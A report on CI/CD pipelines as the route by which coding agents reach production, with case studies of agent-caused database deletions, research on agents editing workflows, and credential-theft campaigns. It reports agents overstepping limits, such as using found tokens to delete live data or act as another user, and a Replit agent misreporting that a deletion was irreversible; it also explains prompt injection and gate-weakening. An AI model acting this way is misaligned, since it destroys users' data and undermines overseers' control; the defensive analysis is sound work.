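# CI/CD Pipelines as an Attack Surface When AI Agents Are Kept Out of Production

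## What a delivery pipeline is and why agents are sent through it

A CI/CD pipeline is the automated system that builds, tests and releases software after each change to its code. Continuous integration (CI) means merging small changes into a shared codebase often and testing each one as it arrives. Continuous delivery (CD) means keeping the software ready to release at any moment. Before pipelines, an engineer would log in to a server and copy the new version across by hand. GitHub Actions, GitLab CI and Jenkins are well-known tools for running pipelines.

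Production means the live systems and data that users depend on. Coding agents are AI models that read and edit code, run tools and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. They can work on production directly if given access, but many organisations only let them propose changes, which the pipeline tests and puts live. This keeps agents away from the customer database, but it also makes the pipeline their only route to production. The pipeline has its own machines, stored passwords and checks, which can fail or be compromised by an attacker, so the rule may lower the risk or only move it there.

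### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose an online shop rounds some prices wrongly, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the error. The shop keeps its code in a GitHub repository, a shared archive that records every version. The agent edits two files in a separate copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that other people and programs can check before it joins the main version.

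Opening the pull request starts the pipeline. The workflow file, which usually sits in the repository beside the code, sets out what to run, when, and with which permissions. GitHub's guide *Understanding GitHub Actions* divides a workflow into jobs and each job into steps. A step runs either a script or an "action", a reusable component that may come from a third party. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which all its steps share, so whatever one step leaves behind is available to the next.

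In the shop's pipeline, the first job fetches the agent's edited code, builds it and runs the tests. Tests and build scripts are programs, so the runner is executing code that an agent wrote and perhaps no person has read. GitHub therefore treats its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and Copilot's workflows wait until a human approves the run. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), this is because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. Waiting for approval also slows the agent down, and since March 2026 a repository's administrators can switch the requirement off.

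A secret is a password, key or token that the pipeline stores for its own use. A test job might need one to download a private software package, and a release job needs a credential to reach the shop's servers. The credential often belongs to a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Whether a job receives any secrets depends partly on what started it. With GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger, an outsider's contribution runs without the repository's secrets or write access to the repository. With a privileged trigger, the outsider's contribution starts a job that has the repository's own permissions or secrets. Projects use such triggers for chores like labelling incoming proposals, but they become dangerous when the job also runs the outsider's code. GitHub's security roadmap for Actions (2026) gives an organisation-wide ban on the privileged trigger as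 an example of a sensible policy.

Tests, security scans and human reviews are gates, meaning checks that a change must pass before merge or release. After the tests pass, a reviewer reads the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. If the repository requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot for the change cannot supply one. GitHub's instructions for reviewing Copilot's output require another reviewer, which prevents one person from writing code through the agent and approving it alone.

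After the approval, somebody merges the change into the main version. The merge starts a second workflow, which builds the release from the merged code and installs it on the shop's servers. This workflow has a credential that can change production, so the agent's fix goes live without the agent ever having one.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule "no agent in production" was first applied to people. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) described how Google was restricting its own engineers' direct access to live systems. They said that many outages came from typos, tests accidentally run against production, or errors in configuration files, and that a malicious insider could cause the same damage on purpose. In one scenario from the slides of Wolafka (2019), an engineer who "just" wants to reboot some servers and delete old data writes a quick script that nobody reviews.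 A mistake in the script widens the target to every machine, and nothing slows it down. Google decided to allow changes to production only if automation makes them, software validates them beforehand, or an engineer uses an emergency override that leaves an audit trail.

In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the worst thing a trusted colleague could do with their access, first out of malice and then by accident. They conclude that even trusted staff must have less access.

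The argument applies to agents with little change. Ping Identity's *Managing Production Environments*, guidance from a company that sells login and identity software, strongly discourages agents from managing production directly because their behaviour is non-deterministic, so the same request may produce different actions on different days. But the rule is far from universal. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the makers of Spawn, a service for building games with AI, whose agents change the live code directly and ship hourly. Those agents are quick because they work close to production, reading every error and bug report themselves. A games company may be able to tolerate an hour of faults, but a firm that keeps other businesses' bookings has more to lose.

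### Three deleted databases

PocketOS, one such firm, makes software that handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account a day later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

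Crane's company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a copy of the system on which developers try things out, the agent hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent a single request, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the live database was gone in nine seconds. The request also deleted the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

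The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the whole database. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The restoration took about an hour once Railway's team started work, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026).

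Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens gave. Crane writes that every token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. On either account, this token gave far more access than its purpose required. Railway's web dashboard already delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

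The agent's written instructions also forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted this rule and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane and much of the press called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards composes a plausible account from the record of the session. It does suggest that the rule was in the text the model was working from and did not prevent the deletion.

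Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported a very similar search for a stray token in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanies a new model. During internal trials, someone asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but it was not logged in. Without asking, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub token that it recognized as another user's, and used it. In another trial, it used a token for the chat service Slack that it had found on its machine. Anthropic had an automated monitor check about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work and found such incidents to be occasional, with no sign of systematic deception. Still, the agent in the GitHub case used somebody else's credential to propose a change, and proposing changes is what agents are supposed to do under the pipeline route.

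The other two deletions are simpler because the agent already had access in both. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the free online course provider DataTalks.Club, was letting the agent Claude Code operate Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what exists. According to Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, that record was still on an old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. During the clean-up, the agent loaded the old record and told Terraform to remove everything listed in it, including the real platform, two and a half years of coursework and the database snapshots. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found a hidden snapshot and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev also blames the decision to delegate such commands to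 an agent, and no longer lets agents execute them.

In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a declared freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone, but Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Within days Replit shipped a release that, according to SaaStr, dealt with many of the problems.

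Keeping agents out of production would have prevented the DataTalks.Club and Replit deletions. PocketOS is a harder case because its agent was working in staging and got into production on its own. The rule therefore works only if the agent can't reach any production credentials, and an agent on a developer's computer can often read whatever the developer can, including files that everyone has forgotten. A post on the forum of the software company Pega, *Lessons from the “AI Agent Just Destroyed our Production Data” debacle*, relays two lessons Willison drew from the case: tested backups should be kept somewhere independent of the production host, and agents should have no production credentials. A commenter there added that any human confirmation has to be built into the tool, because an agent instructed to ask first may not ask.

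### The case for the pipeline route

In its guidance page *Security*, AWS makes the general argument for sending every change through a pipeline, with human staff in mind. Changes enter at a single point, as far from production as possible, and the software then moves unchanged from one environment to the next. If a stage reveals a fault, the fix goes through the pipeline from the beginning. Different people can handle deployment and approval. Since nobody needs to make changes by hand, the organisation can limit write access to the production console to a few people, or to none. AWS argues that having fewer entry points leaves fewer ways to introduce a weakness, and stresses that many console problems are accidents.

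Ping Identity's guidance applies the same idea to agents. The agent can start and query pipeline runs but has no write access to production, because the pipeline holds those credentials. Configuration is stored as files in a repository. When the agent proposes a change, the pipeline previews its effects, a person or an automated check approves or rejects it, and the pipeline applies it if approved. In Ping Identity's example, an agent notices a surge of failed logins, reads the logs, concludes that a recent deployment caused it, and asks the pipeline to restore the last configuration known to work. The request goes through the usual review, and the agent then checks that the service has recovered.

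Had the PocketOS deletion gone through a pipeline, it would have appeared as a line in a diff, with a pause before anything happened. That pause helps even if the agent is careless, but how much it helps depends on the reviewer. Ping Identity calls review the primary mitigation but warns that an agent can write plausible configuration with subtle errors. Grigorev stopped the agent when Terraform listed a surprising number of new resources, but later that evening let it run the command that destroyed the platform because the proposal looked logical.

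Ping Identity allows the gate to be automated, and its agent may retry failed deployments and start the promotion from staging to production. With an automated gate, a change could go from the agent to the live system without a person seeing it. Rollback through version control can restore earlier code or configuration, but not the rows that a bad release deleted from a database. All three companies above recovered their data from copies.

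### The power the pipeline has to hold

A delivery pipeline holds production credentials because releasing anything requires a job that can change production. Anyone who controls that job can change production too. That control can come through the workflow file, the build scripts, the third-party actions that the workflow calls, the machine it runs on, or the person or program that gives approval. Once live, merged code runs with production's permissions and can read or delete whatever the application can. An agent with no production credentials can therefore still get its code run in production if the code passes the pipeline's gates.

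Railway's account shows that the system receiving a request may not distinguish an agent from a pipeline job. The agent presented a valid token, which was all the interface required, and Abdelwahab writes that the agent got the same response a pipeline job would have received.

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub in effect conceded that much of the concern about pipeline security is justified. It wrote that attackers are "targeting CI/CD automation itself, not just the software it builds", and stolen pipeline credentials are a regular part of these attacks. Runners execute untrusted code and handle sensitive credentials, often in the same place. At the time, GitHub attached secrets to a whole repository or organisation, which made it hard to reserve one for a particular job. Its hosted runners could send data anywhere on the internet, and after a break-in an organisation often had little record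 of what had run. GitHub announced narrower secrets, a network firewall and better logs, with previews due within three to nine months.

Sending agents through a pipeline is still useful because a team can watch one pipeline more easily than fifty laptops, where nobody may be watching a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS. But this benefit depends on separating jobs inside the pipeline. Unreviewed code should run only in jobs that hold nothing worth stealing, and the job that can change production should run only code that has passed the pipeline's gates. Barrett and colleagues had a similar concern about automation in general and rejected giving tools implicit authority.

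Three threats can weaken that separation. One is an outside attacker, who needs no AI agent. The attacker can run code on a machine that holds secrets by sending a pull request to a project with a carelessly configured privileged trigger, or by taking over an action that thousands of workflows use.

Another is an agent that an attacker steers. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, such as in a bug report or a comment, to make the agent follow their instructions. The attacker may have no permissions in the repository but can use the agent's. Even the log-reading agent in Ping Identity's example could be exposed, since logs often record what strangers typed.

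The remaining threat is an agent that acts on its own, with no attacker involved, to get its change through. Something blocks its task and it takes a route that nobody authorised, as happened at PocketOS and in Anthropic's trials. In a pipeline, the obstacle is often a gate, and the agent may weaken the gate or cheat to pass its tests.

The defences therefore differ. Withholding secrets from outsiders' pull requests hampers an outside attacker but does little to stop an agent that already has write access to the repository. Screening what an agent reads helps against prompt injection, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where, by every published account, nobody had planted text for the agent to find.

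## How often agents edit pipelines and run inside them

A coding agent can be an author of pipeline changes or a step in the pipeline. As an author, it proposes changes for the pipeline to test and release, sometimes including changes to the pipeline's own files. As a step, it runs inside the pipeline when a workflow file calls it, for example to review each new pull request or sort incoming bug reports. A ban on agents in production allows both roles. But an agent that edits workflow files can change what the gates check and which jobs receive secrets, and an agent that runs as a step may share a machine with those secrets.

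EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's own count, agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, about 110 million, up from 17% in March. Much of the detailed research on what agents change uses pull requests from 2025, so its totals are out of date and its proportions may be too.

### Agents as authors of pipeline changes

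*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often agents edit pipelines. It looks for changes to YAML files in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents (Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex). YAML is a text format that most pipelines use for their configuration, but a lot of other software uses it too. The agents had changed YAML files in 8,031 pull requests across 1,605 repositories.

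Pipeline files made up about 1.1% of the agents' file changes (7,817 of 711,923). The paper's abstract gives the share as 3.25%, but that figure covers YAML files of every kind (23,161 changes). Even 1.1% may be too high for agents' work as a whole, because Ghaleb describes the 711,923 changes as coming only from pull requests that touched YAML.

Counting files understates the exposure, since one edited workflow file among a hundred source files is enough to alter a pipeline. Of the 33,580 pull requests that Ghaleb classified, 2,383 (about 7%) changed pipeline files. Almost all of these edits were to GitHub Actions workflows, as expected in a sample from GitHub.

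Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests with pipeline changes and 71.80% of the rest. The mix of agents probably explains part of the gap, because Codex had the highest merge rates and edited YAML least often, which raises the average for pull requests without pipeline changes. Copilot showed the opposite pattern, with maintainers merging 58.67% of its pull requests with pipeline changes and only 40.92% of its others.

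Ghaleb also measured how often pipelines ran successfully across 99,930 completed workflow runs. The success rate was 75.59% for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files and 74.87% for those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' pipeline changes are as reliable as their regular code and suggests that most may not need extra scrutiny.

The suggestion about scrutiny doesn't follow if the concern is security, because a run succeeds when its steps finish without reporting an error. An agent could give a job wider permissions, pass a secret to a step that doesn't need it, or remove a security scan, and the run would still succeed. Deleting a failing test makes success more likely. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) points out that a passing result gives no independent assurance when the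 pull request alters the workflow that is supposed to validate it.

Ghaleb's data probably miss many pull requests in which an agent took part. AIDev mainly identifies agents that open pull requests from their own accounts or leave a signature, but many developers submit an agent's work under their own names. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) searched individual commits for traces of agents, such as a line crediting an agent as co-author. They studied 349,156 pull requests to infrastructure files, which describe servers, networks and access rights and can be applied to live systems by a pipeline. They found 2.6 undisclosed agent contributions for every disclosed one.

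Barrak and colleagues also found that agents accounted for fewer than 100 infrastructure pull requests a month before May 2025 and for 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total. The median pull request from undisclosed agents changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for humans, so reviewers have about four times as much to read. The researchers estimate that 14.2% of the undisclosed agents' pull requests widened access permissions, compared with 9.8% of the human ones, but the margin of error is too large to establish a difference.

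### When one change covers the code and its deployment

Suppose the online shop wants to resize product photos. The agent writes the new function and edits the workflow file so that the runner installs an image library. Soualhi and Suleiman studied changes like this, which modify application code together with pipeline files, container settings or other deployment files. They used pull requests created in June and July 2025 and merged by the end of August, all from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). The data came from AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, another collection that also contains human pull requests.

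Combined changes made up 4.48% of the agents' merged pull requests in AIDev and 4.55% in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30% of humans' merged pull requests. More than 70% of the agents' combined changes included a pipeline file. The edits were usually small, often to a single deployment file.

To test whether adding deployment files slows a change down, Soualhi and Suleiman paired each combined change with a similar one that touched only application code. They did this because combined changes tend to be larger, and larger changes take longer anyway. Both changes in a pair had to come from the same agent and concern the same part of a codebase and the same family of programming languages. They also had to touch a similar number of application files, and either both included tests or neither did. This produced 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M.

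In AIDev the median time to merge was 3.47 hours for code-only changes and 16.60 hours for combined ones. After further adjustment for size, tests and the repository's popularity, adding deployment files multiplied the time to merge by 3.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 4.1. Pipeline files had the largest effect, a factor of 3.8. But the delay varied widely, and when Soualhi and Suleiman compared the changes within each pair, the median difference was only 0.84 hours. In MOSAIC-3M they found no significant delay, though 80 pairs are too few to rule one out.

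The study's causal claim holds only if the paired changes were alike in every other respect that affects merging, which the matching cannot guarantee. For instance, the records don't show whether a change was an urgent repair or a new feature, and a developer who needs the pipeline altered may be attempting something harder. The sample also leaves out every proposal that maintainers rejected or abandoned, as well as very large changes that had no close match. Limits on what GitHub's interface returns removed 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests from the AIDev sample. The agents studied date from mid-2025.

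The review figures matter more for pipeline safety than the delay. Among the agents' matched combined changes, 43.1% in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M merged without a comment or review from anyone other than the author, typically within about half an hour. For matched human changes of the same kind, the figure was 19.0%. A maintainer may have read the diff and merged it without commenting, but half an hour is a short time to review a change that may affect what the pipeline does with its credentials.

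Soualhi and Suleiman tested whether agents' pull requests get less review because trusted maintainers use agents and merge their own work without review. They looked separately at 2,232 merged pull requests from contributors with no formal role in the project. Other people had reviewed 82.7% of the human-written ones and 63.6% of the agents'. The gap remained after they adjusted for size, tests and popularity.

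Agents' changes were not consistently reviewed more often when they included deployment files. With these files, the review rate rose from 47.5% to 53.1% in AIDev but fell from 52.5% to 36.2% in MOSAIC-3M, though the drop was only borderline statistically significant. A project that wants a person to read every edit to its workflow files therefore has to enforce that with a rule.

### Agents as steps that the pipeline runs

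*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents inside pipelines, starting with 196,938 GitHub repositories. The team chose these without regard to agents, requiring only at least 300 commits and some activity in the past year. In early October 2026, they copied the repositories and searched the full history of their workflow files for signs of twelve named agents.

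About 3.2% of the candidate repositories (6,345) had used an agent workflow, and 4,598 of these still had one at the time of the search. Use was more common in repositories less than a year old (7.9%) than in older ones (2.6%).

These shares are far below the shares of projects that use agents to write code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces of coding agents in about 72% of new projects and 26% of older ones. Their sample included only projects with at least ten stars and a certain amount of code, but this difference in sampling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Most new projects seem to use agents to write code, and relatively few have built one into their workflow files.

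Ogenrwot and colleagues checked their detector by hand. It was right in 96.1% of cases where a workflow used an action made for a particular agent, but in 81.9% of cases where the workflow relied on a typed command, because some commands only install or mention an agent. They also counted a file that prepares a machine for Copilot without starting it. Of 200 workflows they read that contained suggestive words but had not been flagged by the detector, 11 did run an agent.

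A larger omission is Copilot's code review, which posts comments on pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026), it runs on GitHub Actions and needs no setup on GitHub's own runners. A repository can therefore have an agent working in its pipeline without a workflow file for researchers to find. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* states that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the platform and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. The 3.2% is best read as the share of projects that set up an agent workflow themselves.

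Small projects are also missing from Ogenrwot and colleagues' data. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) searched only for agent workflows written with one tool, GitHub Agentic Workflows, and found them in 1,528 repositories, of which only 365 had ten stars or more. Ogenrwot and colleagues found the same type in 506 repositories.

Most agent workflows do supporting work. In the latest versions that Ogenrwot and colleagues examined, 38.4% appeared to be for reviewing changes, 34.4% for triage (sorting and labelling incoming reports), and only 5.7% for writing code.

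A single project can use agents both as authors of changes and as steps in the pipeline. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls it "closed-loop AI review" when one agent contributes a change and another reviews it, though people may also review the change. Khelifi and colleagues describe a more elaborate arrangement in the repository for .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Every twelve hours, one agent investigates pipeline failures and files reports. A second agent reads the reports and proposes repairs. Once a day, a third assesses the work of both, along with maintainers' comments, and proposes edits to the agents' instructions. After maintainers rejected a proposed change to a cryptography test, this process led to a new rule that sends such cases to human specialists. People reviewed the rule before it took effect.

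### The safeguards that workflow files declare

An agent that reviews or triages has to read what other people write, so its workflow needs some protection against strangers. Ogenrwot and colleagues checked 9,265 current agent workflows for several kinds of protection.

Of the workflows triggered by an issue or a comment, 85% limit who can start the agent. This makes sense because almost anyone can comment on a public repository, and each run costs money and carries a risk.

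A workflow file can also declare what the job's access token may do, for example read the code but not change it. Only 19% of the same issue- and comment-driven workflows do this. The other 81% get the default permissions set for the repository or organisation. Those may be strict, but the workflow file doesn't show them, and somebody could later loosen them without changing the file.

The third protection is pinning, which ties an action to an exact version by its cryptographic fingerprint. Without pinning, a workflow usually refers to an action by a label such as a version number, and whoever controls the action can move that label to different code. In these workflows, projects had pinned 24% of the actions made for running agents.

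Workflows that run on a schedule or by hand show the opposite pattern, with fewer limits on who can start them and more declared permissions and pinned versions. Outsiders normally cannot start these workflows, but they can still expose an agent to prompt injection through the text it reads. For example, an agent that sorts the day's bug reports every night reads text written by strangers. Khelifi and colleagues found written instructions on resisting prompt injection in only 9.4% of the workflows they labelled, though a project may have technical protections elsewhere.

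The most worrying group is the 327 workflows with a privileged trigger. Only 55% of them limit who can set them off, which leaves nearly 150 with no limit that the researchers could detect. An agent usually needs a paid credential to reach its AI model, but GitHub's ordinary trigger withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests. A project that wants an agent to review strangers' contributions may therefore use the privileged trigger so that the agent can work.

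Attackers have exploited agent workflows of this general kind, but nobody has shown that all of these workflows are vulnerable. The risk depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do, whether the job also runs the outsider's code, and which secrets it receives.

Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories drop their agent workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. The estimates come from survival analysis, which can include repositories observed for less than the full year. Some organisations removed workflows from many repositories at once, so the figures don't directly measure disappointment with agents. Thirty-three repositories belonging to the infrastructure company Pulumi lost their Copilot setup files together, and 32 repositories of packages for the programming language R dropped their agent workflows on a single day in September 2026.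 A project that moves its agent to a shared workflow stored elsewhere also appears to have dropped it. Removing a workflow doesn't complete the security clean-up, because deleting the file leaves its stored credential in place.

### What public repositories cannot show about companies

All of these studies rely on public repositories, but private ones hold about 82% of the source code on GitHub, according to heise online's *GitHub*. A company that bans agents from production probably keeps most of its code in private repositories. Agents do run in private pipelines. In June 2026, GitHub began counting Copilot's reviews of private repositories against customers' allowance of pipeline time (GitHub, 2026). But outside researchers cannot count how many private workflow files start an agent, or how often agents edit those files.

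The risks in private repositories may be higher or lower. Strangers can't open a pull request on a private repository, so a privileged trigger is less dangerous there, although text they write can still reach an agent through customer complaints or logs. But many public projects only publish a software package, while a company's pipeline often has credentials for live systems that hold customer data. Companies may also review changes differently. Soualhi and Suleiman caution that their results may not apply to companies with dedicated reliability teams and gradual releases, which expose a change to a few users first.

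A public repository shows only part of a project's defences. Its workflow files record what the project declared, not what ran. GitHub keeps the default token permissions and stored secrets in settings outside the code, which the researchers could not inspect. Ogenrwot and colleagues therefore present their figures on who can start an agent as exploratory, not as a definitive security assessment.

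## Secrets, tokens and service accounts held by the pipeline

The PocketOS deletion showed that a hosting provider may check only the credential sent with a request. The safety of the pipeline route therefore depends on who can make a pipeline job use a production credential, how long the credential stays valid, and how much of production it gives access to.

### How a job proves its right to act

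In the simplest method, an administrator saves a secret, such as a password or key, in the repository's settings, and a workflow file refers to it by name. On GitHub, anyone who can push a branch to the repository can usually add a workflow file whose job receives the secret, unless an administrator has restricted the secret to jobs that someone must approve. The secret gives whatever access its issuer allowed, and anyone who steals it can generally use it from another computer.

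A stored secret works until it expires or someone replaces or cancels it, which can take years. *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, which searches for leaked credentials, found 543,699 that still worked in public GitHub repositories, some exposed for more than 16 years. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that roughly 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub turned on leak protection by default. People had left these credentials in their code, and outsiders can't run the same search on the secrets that pipelines store. But an owner who leaves a published key valid for years is unlikely to replace a hidden one sooner.

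The repository token lasts a much shorter time. GitHub creates one at the start of each job, and it works only in the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job ends or when it reaches a time limit, which is six hours on GitHub's own runners and 24 hours on runners that the customer operates. Anyone who can start a job can have its code use the token, within the permissions set by the workflow or repository. A thief must act while the job is running, but a token with write permission may let them alter a build script that later jobs will execute.

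A service account at a cloud provider often gives the most access, because release jobs use it to replace servers or change databases. A job can authenticate as the account with a stored key. If the runner is a cloud machine, the provider may attach the account to the machine, and programs running there can then often use it without a key. Credentials obtained this way are temporary, so someone who steals them loses access when they expire, unless the account is allowed to create new keys or change who may use it.

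With OpenID Connect (OIDC), a short-lived identity token replaces the stored key. The job requests this token from GitHub, which signs a statement of the repository, workflow and branch the job belongs to. The cloud provider verifies the signature, checks the statement against a rule the firm set in advance, and gives the job temporary access to the service account. Anyone who can start a job that satisfies the rule can use the account, so a rule that accepts every branch gives access to as many people as a stored secret does.

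Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries, the public libraries from which developers download software components. The registry accepts a release from a named pipeline based on its identity token, so the pipeline doesn't need a stored publishing password. GitHub lists npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and several other registries that support it. GitHub also says that, as a side benefit, when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, people investigate whether it was published with stolen credentials.

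### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm has twenty production systems and ten coding agents. Each agent starts with its own credential for two of the systems. The firm then replaces these credentials with one deployment identity, a service account that can change all twenty systems. The pipelines of forty repositories can use this identity from any branch. Sixty developers, the ten agents and five automation accounts can each push to at least one of those repositories.

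| | Ten agents with credentials | One shared deployment identity |
|---|---|---|
| Standing production credentials | 10 | 1, or 0 with short-lived tokens |
| Parties able to use production access | 10 | 75 |
| Systems reachable from one theft | 2 | 20 |

The number of credentials falls, while the other two numbers rise. The ten agents are still among the 75 parties, because an agent that can push a branch can start a run.

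A rough calculation shows how the two increases combine. It assumes that each agent credential in the first arrangement, and each account in the second, has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year. With ten credentials that each open two systems, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, and the expected number of systems exposed is 10 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.2. With 75 accounts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53%, and the expected number is about 10.6 because any one account opens all twenty systems. The shared identity would match the first arrangement's expected exposure only if each account were about 75 times less likely to be stolen than an agent credential.

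The calculation understates the case for the pipeline in two ways. It assumes that the firm built the shared identity to replace the agents' credentials, but many firms had a pipeline long before they had agents. If this firm already had one, and the agents could already push to its repositories, withdrawing their credentials lowers the total from eleven to one without raising any other figure. The calculation also counts only theft, not agents' mistakes, which a pipeline's tests and reviews may catch.

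The firm can also undo most of the increase by giving each repository its own identity, with access only to the system that the repository deploys. It could accept that identity only from the main branch, after a second person has approved the change. A stolen identity would then give access to one system, and most of the 75 parties could no longer start a production run alone, though an administrator who can override those rules still could.

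### The wfx-loot campaign

In November 2026 an attacker used stolen accounts in the way the example describes. The security company Aikido discovered the campaign and named it wfx-loot. Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, 61,764 probed repositories, and at least 1,835 repositories in which the credential stealer ran (Bailey 2026, *wfx-loot*).

The probe was a harmless-looking pull request that tested whether a stolen token could write to the repository, so a probed repository was not necessarily compromised. Researchers established that the attacker then ran the stealer in about 3% of the probed repositories. *WFX Phantom*, an analysis by another security company, StepSecurity, explains that the attacker pushed the stealer only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run.

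The figure of 1,835 is a minimum because the attacker usually reversed the change and deleted the run record within a minute, often leaving only a missing number in the run history. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers also cannot see private repositories, and that the script contained settings for them.

The attacker used valid tokens belonging to real developers and bots to open pull requests and push changes, as their owners would, and did not exploit a bug in GitHub. Each account led the attacker to about thirteen repositories on average. In 10,431 cases, the attacker probed a repository that the account did not own but could access as a collaborator or through an organisation.

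StepSecurity traced 173 probes, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from the hosting company Fly.io. Users had let the app act on their behalf by connecting it to their accounts, and they may have forgotten doing so. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and could not say how the attacker obtained the tokens.

Once running, the stealer collected the pipeline's secrets, cloud credentials, and tokens for AI tools such as Copilot and Cursor. Zorz reports that it immediately used the cloud credentials to create long-lived AWS keys and to rewrite the rule on an AWS role so that any AWS account could use the role. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it added rules that let workflows in the compromised repository keep signing in after the owner had replaced every token. Replacing all the stolen secrets therefore does not shut the attacker out. The owner must also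 find and remove these changes in every cloud account that the workflows could reach.

The stealer also forged passing results for the automated checks required on protected branches. A firm that relies on these checks needs to control who can report their results, because anyone holding a token with enough permissions may be able to report a pass for a test that never ran.

### Megalodon and the October campaigns

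Six months earlier, another attacker had planted malicious workflow files in thousands of repositories. SafeDep, the security company that discovered the Megalodon campaign, counted 5,718 malicious commits (recorded changes) to 5,561 repositories on 18 May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that SafeDep timed the campaign from 11:36 to 17:48 UTC, just over six hours. The count does not establish that secrets left every repository.

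The attacker used stolen tokens or keys to push directly to the repositories' main branches, disguising the changes as routine maintenance by build bots. StepSecurity attributes this to weak branch protection. If a repository doesn't require review, anyone with write access can change the workflow file without opening a pull request. Most of the planted workflows ran on every later change, but a stealthier variant ran only when someone started it manually. SafeDep reasoned that the attacker had targeted so many repositories that only a small fraction needed to yield usable tokens.

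Malware on developers' own computers probably stole the accounts. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers (malware that copies saved passwords and tokens), matched 331 of the 978 usernames it examined to infected machines and found more matches through email addresses. It concluded that infostealers were the only source. The matches are good evidence that infostealers played a large part, but matching a third of the usernames doesn't show that every account was stolen this way.

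October's news reports covered several campaigns, but more than one report described GhostAction. That campaign dates from September 2025, when GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, found that it had stolen 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. It returned on 31 August 2026 and reached 772 public repositories by the end of September. On 8 and 9 October it spread to more than 30,000 repositories through about 1,900 compromised accounts, according to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026). The security company Socket counted more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories in an attack that The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) also identifies as GhostAction.

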